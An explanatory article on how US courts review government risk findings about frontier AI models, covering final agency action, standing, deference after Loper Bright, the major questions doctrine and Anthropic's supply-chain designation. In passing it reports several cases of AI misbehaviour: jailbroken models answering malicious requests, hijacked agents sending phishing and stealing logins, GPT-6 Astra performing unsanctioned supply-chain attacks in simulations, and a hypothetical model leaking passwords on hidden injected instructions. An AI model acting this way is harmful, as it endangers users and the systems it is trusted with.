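# Challenging government risk findings about frontier AI models: legal standards of review and claims of overreach

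## What a government risk finding is and how courts review one

A risk finding is a government body's stated conclusion that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the company that develops it, poses a particular danger. Most such findings concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable at the time of their release. The dangers range from help with cyberattacks or biological weapons to unreliable behaviour inside military systems. Some findings are not binding, while others cut a company off from its customers within days. In judicial review, a court examines whether a government decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Courts in the United States issued their first major rulings on risk findings about frontier AI in 2026.

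Many risk findings rest on a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also concluded that security shortcomings and censorship in the DeepSeek models may endanger developers, consumers and national security. That conclusion is the risk finding, and it depends on a judgement about who will use the models and what other protections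 will be in place. A developer can dispute the measurements, or accept them and dispute the risk finding drawn from them.

### Findings ranked by legal effect

A published test report ranks lowest because it changes nobody's rights or duties. The DeepSeek evaluation is one example. Another is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from a Beijing company. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biology questions at a higher rate than the American models in the comparison. The report did not require anyone to stop using GLM-5.2. A developer can still lose business because of a report. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".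 A cautious buyer might well choose to go elsewhere after reading that, even though the government has not required it.

The government can also make a request to a company, which has no legal force. CNN's Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of access process should become the long-term default. A company may not feel free to refuse such a request when the government making it also controls exports and awards contracts.

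A classification places a model in a category that may carry legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a category of "covered frontier models" that carries no such duties. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The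 order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing and creates no enforceable rights against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes as a weakness that major developers can decline to take part.

A designation that excludes a supplier has immediate legal consequences, at least for sales to the government. The leading example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product could compromise government systems. MeriTalk reported that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and that Anthropic said it was considering further review. It also reported that a California judge had ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in a separate case about broader restrictions.

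A licence requirement reaches private customers too. Under export controls, a company usually needs the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled item abroad and, in many cases, to share controlled technology with foreign nationals at home. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gold reported that Anthropic had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees, and that it disabled customer access to both models until Commerce eased and then lifted the controls.

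The most severe measures are fines and orders to withdraw a model from the market. The AI Act gives the European Commission both powers over general-purpose models. An earlier order under data-protection law had an effect similar to withdrawal. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. The authority was concerned about privacy and the protection of minors rather than dangerous capabilities, so the episode is an imperfect precedent for a risk finding about a frontier model.

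This ranking is by legal force, which poorly predicts commercial damage. A request that keeps a flagship model out of most of its market may cost more than a designation that closes off one customer, but the designation is much easier to challenge in court.

### Bodies that test and bodies that bind

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its website now gives its name as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change fits a presidential directive to stop using the words "artificial intelligence" in the federal government, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten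 national security, and assess foreign models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies with such agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

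None of this gives CAISI the power to order anything. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. In the case of the June export controls, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. The article also reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June, so CAISI does not control its own publications either. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17, according to NIST (2026), so the halt was either short or partial.

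The United Kingdom's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, has £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. On September 28, 2026, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But UK AISI cannot block a release. The trade association techUK (2024) described its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as certifications that a system is safe or unsafe, and stressed that the institute is not a regulator. This was still the case in the autumn of 2026. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised new government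 plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Only bodies that a legislature has given the power can make binding decisions: the Commerce Department over exports, the Defense Department over its own purchasing, and the European Commission over models on the EU market. They don't have to run tests themselves. They can use a report from CAISI or act on information from a company, as the government did in June, when Gold reported that the trigger was a jailbreak Amazon said it had found. Once one of these bodies relies on a test report, the report matters legally, because a developer that challenges the body's order can also challenge the evidence behind it.

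The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) falls between the two groups. Under Executive Order 14409, the director decides which models count as covered frontier models, but the decision imposes no duty on a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework it finalised in August, so outsiders could not check the wider testing arrangements either. While participation is voluntary, a developer's main protection against a bad classification is the option to decline to take part, rather than a lawsuit.

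### The questions a court asks

In the United States, the default rules for suing a federal agency come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Under the Act, courts must set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's legal authority, skips a required procedure, violates the Constitution, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act does not cover the President's own actions, and Congress can provide a different way to challenge particular decisions, as it did for some supply-chain exclusions.

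A judge in an APA case works mainly from the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided, and does not normally hold a trial about whether the model is dangerous. The government's lawyers therefore cannot support a weak finding with a test that the agency ran afterwards, and the judge may refuse to consider benchmark results that the developer withheld from the agency.

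An invented case shows how the questions differ. A statute lets an agency bar government departments from buying software that outsiders could use to break into government systems, if it first gives the supplier notice and a chance to reply. The agency tests a model named Heron as an email assistant. In 30 of 100 simulated runs, Heron follows instructions the testers hid in a message and sends out a user's password. The agency concludes that Heron endangers government systems. Without warning the developer, it orders departments to stop buying Heron and orders the developer to stop selling it to anyone.

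A court can hear the case only if the developer has a real injury and, under the APA, is challenging a final agency action, which is a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. Both orders qualify. If the agency had only posted the test result on its website, the developer would probably have had no APA case, even if it had lost many customers as a result.

The agency had the power to ban government purchases but not all other sales, because the statute concerns what departments buy. Even a hundred failures in a hundred runs would not give the agency power over other sales.

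Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and adequately explained how its evidence supports its conclusion. Some statutes call for "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion even if others would reject it. Thirty leaked passwords in a hundred runs would probably support the purchasing ban under either standard. That could change if the version departments buy has a filter against hidden instructions and the agency switched it off for the test without explaining why the result still applied.

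The procedure was unfair because it did not meet the statute's requirement of notice and a chance to reply. The purchasing ban therefore fails on procedure, although the government had the power to impose it and probably had enough evidence.

*Did the agency infringe a constitutional right?* The lack of notice may also violate the constitutional right to due process. If an internal memo shows that officials picked Heron because its developer had publicly criticised the agency, the developer also has a free-speech claim, which accurate test results would not automatically defeat.

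A judge can suspend a decision while the case is heard (a stay) and cancel it at the end (vacatur). Vacatur would end the general sales ban, and the agency could not reimpose it under the same statute. The agency might reimpose the purchasing ban within weeks, once it had sent the developer its results and addressed the reply.

How closely a judge examines these points depends on deference, the weight a court gives to an agency's own judgement. Federal agencies now get little deference on what a statute means. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges interpret statutes for themselves, though they may find an agency's reading persuasive. On questions of fact, they ask whether the agency's view was reasonable, even if they disagree with it. They defer more to predictions in technical fields, where nobody can yet prove the outcome, and often more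 still to judgements about national security. A finding that a frontier model might fail in a future military operation combines a technical prediction with a security judgement, so a developer who contests only the science starts at a disadvantage.

### Two meanings of overreach

Critics of a risk finding often accuse the government of overreach, which can refer to two legal claims. One is that the agency lacked the power to act, as with the order to stop all sales of Heron. The other is that the agency misused a power it does have, by relying on inadequate evidence, following an improper procedure or acting for an improper reason. In political argument, people also use the word for lawful decisions they think are heavy-handed, but that complaint is for legislators and voters to address.

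A claim that the agency lacked power depends mostly on a statute's wording, where judges defer to the agency least. If the claim succeeds, the agency cannot fix the problem with better tests and needs another statute or a narrower order. A claim that the agency misused its power requires the developer to challenge the agency's record, where judges defer most, and a win may only send the finding back for the agency to redo properly.

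Lawyers can sometimes frame one grievance either way. If officials use a procurement power to punish a supplier for a contract dispute, the supplier can argue that Congress never gave them a power for that purpose, or that they abused a power they had. Anthropic's case raised both arguments. The company alleged unlawful retaliation, a claim about the government's reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected to the statute's reach. MeriTalk reported her view that Congress had aimed it at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

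## When a finding can be taken to court

A developer that objects to a finding must first show that a court can hear the complaint. Challenges to many of the most damaging findings fail at this point, before a judge looks at the tests. Unless another statute provides for review, the APA lets people sue only over "final agency action", and only where they have no other adequate remedy in court. The plaintiff must also have standing (a real injury that a court order could repair), and the dispute must be ripe (ready for a judge to decide).

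### The two conditions for final action

The APA does not define "final", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* points out. Courts use the two-part test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not qualify. It must also determine someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

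In *Bennett*, the Supreme Court held that a Fish and Wildlife Service opinion was final even though it looked like advice. The Service had written it for another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, about how the use of reservoir water would affect endangered species. The Bureau could lawfully harm those species only if it followed the opinion's conditions, and violating those conditions risked civil and even criminal penalties. The opinion therefore changed the Bureau's legal position.

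A statement of fact can also be final if the law attaches consequences to it. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed landowners to challenge the Corps' formal determination that their property contained federally protected waters. That determination denied them the several years of protection from government enforcement that the opposite finding would have given them. Four years earlier, in *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Court had easily found an order to comply with water-pollution law final, because it told a couple what they had to do with their land.

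Before *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), commercial harm counted for more in deciding whether an agency action was final. According to the Congressional Research Service, an action could be final if it was definitive and had a "direct and immediate" effect on a company's daily business. The Supreme Court said *Bennett* drew together the earlier cases without overturning them, but its test has in effect replaced the older one. A developer that lost half its customers after a bad government test report could have made a respectable argument under the older test, but now it has to identify a legal consequence.

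A published model evaluation usually meets the first condition. When CAISI tests a model and publishes the results as its own findings, it has finished its work. Staff opinions are less certain to meet this condition. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, once refused to review a letter from a division of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because the Commission itself could still take a different view. The dissenting judge, whose opinion The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted, objected that the majority had considered finality only from the agency's side and ignored the letter's effect on the businesses concerned. Most evaluations fail the second condition because they do not change what the law requires of the developer or its customers.

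### A carcinogen report and a press release

The closest precedent for a damaging test report comes from tobacco. In January 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report classifying second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and attributing to it about 3,000 lung-cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Tobacco companies and growers sued that June. They said the EPA had departed from its own risk-assessment guidelines, reached an arbitrary conclusion and failed to properly set up an advisory committee that was supposed to include industry.

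A trial judge in North Carolina agreed to hear the case because EPA's report had practical effects. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property and vehicles, had already cited it to justify banning tobacco in its vehicles. The judge also expected the public to panic at any link between a product and cancer. In 1998 he cancelled the report's first six chapters, partly because he thought EPA might have reached a different conclusion if it had listened to an industry representative.

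The Fourth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, overturned that victory in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002). It accepted that EPA had finished its deliberations but found that the report had no legal consequences. Congress had authorised the research in a 1986 statute that expressly barred EPA from using it to regulate. GSA and private businesses were free to follow the report or ignore it, so their smoking bans were their own decisions.

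The judges relied on two Supreme Court cases in which an agency had advised the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the advice was a census count that the President used to work out each state's seats in Congress. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it was a list of military bases to close, which the President had to accept or reject as a whole. Both agencies had strongly influenced the outcome, but the legal effect came from the President's decision. By the same reasoning, if a model evaluation leads a department to drop a supplier, the legal effect comes from the department's decision, not the evaluation.

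The Fourth Circuit acknowledged that the report had great practical consequences and affected thousands of livelihoods, and said that EPA had not explained why it excluded any meaningful industry representative. But it feared that if pressure on third parties were enough to allow a challenge, almost any government publication could end up in court.

An AI developer could try to distinguish the case on the ground that Congress had expressly forbidden EPA to regulate under the 1986 statute, whereas no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. This probably wouldn't be enough, because a body with no regulatory power can't create legal duties either, and the Fourth Circuit's other reasons apply directly to a model evaluation. A more promising route appears in a footnote to the judgment. The tobacco companies had chosen not to challenge GSA's vehicle ban, and the government suggested in its brief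 that such a challenge might have been unobjectionable. An AI developer would likewise have a better chance suing the department that bans its model than the body that tested it.

Six months after the tobacco ruling, a court reached the opposite result in a case about an EPA press release. For decades, EPA had accepted pesticide-safety data from tests that outside parties ran on people. In December 2001, it asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise on the ethics of such tests and announced in the press release that it would not consider any of them in the meantime. Pesticide makers sued, and EPA answered that the announcement was only a statement of policy, with an exception for studies that the law required it to consider.

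In *CropLife America v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the D.C. Circuit held that an EPA press release was a binding regulation, and cancelled it because EPA had issued it without the notice and comment period that the law required. Under the release, manufacturers could no longer rely on evidence that EPA had accepted before, and the agency's officials could not make exceptions. The court looked at the release's effect and did not consider itself bound by EPA's description of it as mere policy.

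Although the dispute was about whether EPA's press release was a "regulation" under food-safety law, the D.C. Circuit looked for the same kind of binding effect that was missing in the tobacco case. The release had that effect because it changed how EPA would decide applications from the companies that sued, whereas the tobacco report changed how other people thought about smoking. The length and form of the document made no difference, nor did the size of the commercial loss.

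A government body could therefore turn an evaluation into final action by adding a single sentence. If the Commerce Department published a test report and added that it would reject any bid involving the model, developers could challenge that rule even if it appeared only in a press release, much as an order against Anthropic issued on social media counted as final action. A deadline can have a similar effect. In a case about rat poison, the D.C. Circuit (2010) described how EPA issued a risk decision and then told a manufacturer that its products would count as misbranded from June 14, 2011 unless it changed them. Selling a misbranded pesticide is illegal, so the manufacturer faced legal consequences as well as embarrassment. Repeating an old position, by contrast, does not create a new action to challenge. Environmental Law Reporter's *Independent Equip. Dealers Ass'n v. EPA* (2004) summarises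 a D.C. Circuit ruling that a letter restating EPA's earlier view on engine labels was not reviewable.

### Injury and timing

Lost customers can count as an injury for standing if the government caused the loss. In the tobacco case, the trial judge found economic and reputational damage, and thought that cancelling the report would reduce the stigma, help sales recover and discourage further smoking bans. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether he was right about standing. A developer whose customers cancelled contracts and named a CAISI report as the reason could make a similar argument for standing, but it would still have no final action to challenge, because losing customers would injure it without changing anyone's legal rights.

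Standing is harder to show when the only complaint is that the government published something inaccurate. The Information Quality Act requires federal agencies to issue guidelines on the accuracy of what they publish and to let affected people ask for corrections. In 2003 the Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce used it to challenge findings by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute suggesting that eating less salt would lower everyone's blood pressure. They said this was true only of certain groups and asked for the underlying data, which the agency refused to provide.

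In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that the Information Quality Act gives outsiders no legal right to accurate information or to the data behind it, so the agency's refusal to provide them had not caused an injury that a federal court could recognise. The court considered only those two supposed rights, not lost sales, so a developer with proof of commercial damage might still establish standing. It would then face the Fourth Circuit's tobacco ruling on finality. NIST has its headquarters in Maryland, where both decisions bind the federal trial courts. A developer could probably sue in Washington instead, but the Fourth Circuit noted that the D.C. Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about finality in 1988, in a case about how customers and workers reacted to government information on safety equipment.

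A developer can still use the correction procedure without going to court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Information Quality Act* reports that in the procedure's early years, agencies received 85 substantive requests over two fiscal years and initially denied 45. Of the 28 denials appealed, agencies had upheld 13 by the end of fiscal 2004. These figures are old and come from other fields, but they suggest that a well-documented request is worth making, particularly if the error can be checked, such as a test of the wrong model version.

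To decide whether a dispute is ripe, courts ask whether the issue is ready for a decision and whether waiting would cause hardship. In *CropLife*, EPA had already settled its rule, and the companies would have had no further chance to argue against it before the agency. A judge reviewing a model evaluation would often have to guess how the model would be used. If the developer disputes that its model would endanger government systems, the answer may depend on which department uses it, for what work and behind what filters. Once a department bans the model for a stated use, a court has a specific decision to examine.

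### CAISI's published evaluations

The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 contained serious accusations. Besides the jailbreak results, NIST reported that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick called the exercise a comparison of American and "adversary AI".

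President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but that instruction gives the results no legal force. A suit against the evaluation itself would almost certainly fail for lack of final agency action.

CAISI's later evaluations have the same legal status, though some of their findings are less negative. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model appeared to match American ones released only two months earlier. CAISI used some non-public tests and had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to suit the result. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's picture of a widening gap, since an independent index showed the gap holding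 fairly steady. DeepSeek could not get a court to settle that dispute, though it could argue its side publicly.

By the summer, CAISI was reporting on models with stronger cyber capabilities. It judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. NIST then reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. On September 17, CAISI published an assessment calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

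A finding that a model could help attackers makes injury harder to prove, because customers can read the same warning to governments as evidence that the model is very good. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described Mozilla's chief technology officer switching to Kimi K3 for much of his daily work, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase turning to Chinese models to cut costs. A developer whose American business is growing would struggle to show that a government report had damaged that business, although the developer might point to particular customers who left.

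Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, months before CAISI's evaluation, so these first government bans did not depend on it. A clearer example of later reliance is a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which cited NIST's finding about the cyber capabilities of the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind the GLM series. The committees compared the spread of Chinese models with that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove.

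Zhipu could not use the APA against that report either, because the Act does not apply to Congress. If Congress banned the model by statute, the company would need a constitutional argument, and a flaw in CAISI's testing would help it much less. An agency's purchasing ban would be easier to challenge, because the company could contest the agency's use of CAISI's results.

### Open investigations

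Courts normally won't hear a challenge to an investigation because the agency has not yet reached a decision. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003), safety officials had told a manufacturer that they intended to make a preliminary finding that its fire sprinklers were hazardous, and asked it to take corrective action voluntarily. The company sued, arguing that sprinklers were not consumer products. As the D.C. Circuit later explained in *CropLife*, the agency had taken no final action because it had not ordered the company to do anything. The company would also get a formal hearing before the commission could make a binding finding.

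The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies also can't be challenged as final agency action while it remains open. News of an investigation can frighten customers and investors, and answering the agency's questions is expensive, but neither is the kind of legal consequence that *Bennett* requires. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to review even a formal FTC complaint against oil companies, because the agency had alleged a violation but not yet decided whether there was one. An AI company can fight a demand for documents if the FTC asks a court to enforce it. It can also go to court early to claim that the agency's structure is unconstitutional, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), but not to argue that its models are safe.

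### Regulation by publicity

Under these rules, a government can damage a company without the company being able to challenge it in court. An agency that wants customers to abandon a model may largely achieve that by publishing an alarming report, and avoid the lawsuit that a ban would invite. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* makes this complaint about the tobacco ruling. The foundation, which filed a brief supporting the companies, argued that a federal statement that a product causes cancer can do severe damage and that those affected should be able to contest it.

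Some critics object to the *Bennett* test itself. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that its requirement of legal consequences effectively stops courts from reviewing non-binding agency documents before enforcement. This is a bigger problem for the subject of a CAISI evaluation than for most regulated companies, because CAISI has nothing to enforce and the subject may never get a chance to sue. Hickman and Thomson (2023), in *Pursuing Pragmatic Finality in Agency Action*, argue for a more pragmatic test. The Cato Institute (2016) went further in its *Hawkes* brief, arguing that the requirement conflicts with the APA and its presumption in favour of judicial review. The Supreme Court ruled for the landowners in that case but kept the requirement.

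The government replies that it must be able to warn people before it is ready to regulate, and sometimes when it has no power to regulate. If every warning could lead to a lawsuit, officials would have a reason to water down their findings or say nothing. The Fourth Circuit thought that objections to controversial research belonged in the political process. A company can also answer a report with its own evidence, which would not free it from a ban. The government's argument is weaker when it withholds its test data or when officials privately threaten the company's customers, though such threats may give the company a separate constitutional claim.

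The tobacco litigation has evidence for both sides. The trial judge cancelled the core of a report whose main conclusion was that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and later research firmly supported that conclusion. But the companies had a substantial complaint about how EPA had treated the industry, and they lost after nine years in court without an appeal court ruling on that complaint. Frontier models change much faster than tobacco. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI had published a report on its successor by mid-September, so even a quick lawsuit over the GLM-5.2 report would probably have ended after most customers had switched to another model.

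## Whether the agency had the legal power to act

A developer that challenges a binding order in court can argue that no statute authorized the agency to issue it. Congress passed most of the laws a government might use against a frontier model decades before such models existed. Officials therefore have to argue that those laws cover frontier models, and the result depends on who interprets their wording and how clearly it must authorize the agency's action.

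### Judges read the statute for themselves

For forty years, a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred a different one. The Supreme Court established that rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In the later case, a federal agency had told herring boat owners to pay up to $710 a day for the observers who came aboard to collect data. The statute let the agency require observers and made owners pay for them in three other situations, but it did not mention payment by herring boats. Lower courts upheld the charge, with one relying expressly on the statute's ambiguity. The Supreme Court held that the APA requires judges to decide a statute's meaning for themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v.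 Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains.

A judge is more likely to find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. An agency that first claims power over AI models when it wants to restrict one will benefit little from this.

*Loper Bright* also left agencies discretion where Congress has deliberately given it to them. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) quotes the Court's instruction that judges "must respect the delegation" while making sure the agency stays within it. Suppose a statute lets a department exclude suppliers that pose an "unacceptable" risk, but only if the risk is created by an "adversary". Officials have discretion over how much risk to accept, but the judge decides what "adversary" means. Lawyers will therefore argue about whether a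 disputed phrase limits the agency or gives it discretion, as they did over "supply chain risk" in Anthropic's litigation.

Some questions mix law and fact, such as whether a particular model belongs in a regulated category. In the 1940s the Supreme Court let an agency decide whether a railroad that burned coal counted as a coal "producer", because Congress had specifically assigned that decision to the agency. But the Court was inconsistent even then, and an agency that classifies models can't count on the same deference unless its statute clearly assigns it that task.

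### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims enormous economic or political power must show that Congress clearly authorised it, and a court will not infer that power from vague words. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). EPA had authority to set pollution limits for power plants using the "best system of emission reduction", and claimed that this allowed it to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources across the country. The Court accepted that the word "system" could be read that broadly, but did not believe Congress would have granted such power through a little-used part of the Clean Air Act.

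The next big test was the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). IEEPA lets the President "regulate" imports in a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs. Six justices held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, and noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

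Only three of those six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text in context was enough. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". This may not weaken a developer's challenge much, because Justice Kagan also asks whether Congress has ever delegated such a power before, or would be likely to.

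The tariff ruling would do little to help a developer challenge an outright ban under IEEPA. The statute lists "prevent or prohibit" among the President's powers, and the majority contrasted the powers Congress had listed with the power to tax, which the statute omits.

### Disagreement over national security

The government would defend most restrictions on frontier models as national security measures, and the justices disagree on whether the major questions doctrine applies to such measures. Justice Kavanaugh argued that it does not in a 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. He reasoned that Congress normally wants the President to have flexibility to protect the country, so requiring especially clear wording would misread what Congress meant. The New Republic noted at the time that this argument could help the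 administration defend its tariffs. Kavanaugh repeated the argument in his dissent in the tariff case, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, and added that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute.

Chief Justice Roberts refused to make an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergencies or for tariffs that affect foreign relations. But he relied on the Constitution's grant of peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers. Justice Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional authority of his own, such as command of the armed forces. He objected to a general exception for foreign affairs because so much domestic policy has effects abroad, including the climate policy to which the Court had applied the doctrine in *West Virginia*.

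No majority has therefore applied the doctrine to a national security statute or exempted one from it. A developer's argument is probably weakest when the military refuses to buy its model, since the President commands the military. It is much stronger when the government tries to stop an American company from selling to American customers. The *Harvard Law Review* note *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* observes that recent administrations have used national security to justify restructuring the domestic economy, whereas earlier ones mostly used economic strength to influence foreigners. An order to keep a model off the American market would fit the recent pattern.

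### Existing federal powers

Congress has not passed a law that expressly lets an agency block the release of a frontier model because the model is dangerous. An agency that wanted to stop a release would have to rely on a more general power. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews before the President signed Executive Order 14409, but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

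The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. To justify using the Act against a model, the government could cite its broad wording and the shortage of computing power, which the President might redirect from a risky release to defence work. The developer would reply that Congress wrote the Act to get the government things it needs, and that blocking a model's release supplies it with nothing. A trained model also isn't scarce, because copies cost almost nothing, even if the chips that run it are in short supply.

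Such an order would also fare badly under the factors Justice Gorsuch considers in major questions cases. He asks whether the government has found a new power in an old statute, how earlier administrations read the statute, whether the power suits the official's expertise, and whether the wording is oblique. President Biden did issue an order in 2023 that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on powerful models and their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But Biden's order relied on a power to gather information about industry, which is poor support for a power to stop a product.

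For foreign models, the Commerce Department can use its rules on the supply chain for information and communications technology. These rules let it prohibit a transaction if a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct the supplier, and if the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security. In 2024 Commerce used them to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. A chatbot that runs on servers in China is a similar case, because Chinese officials could order the developer to hand over users' data or alter the service. Words such as "undue" and "unacceptable" give Commerce the kind of discretion that judges must respect under *Loper Bright*.

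An American developer could simply answer an order under these rules by saying that no adversary controls it. A Chinese developer of an open-weight model would need a different argument. The supply-chain rules rest on IEEPA, which, as the Supreme Court noted, requires the President to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. IEEPA also bars him from restricting trade in "information or informational materials". Judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they temporarily blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether a downloadable file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would count as informational material.

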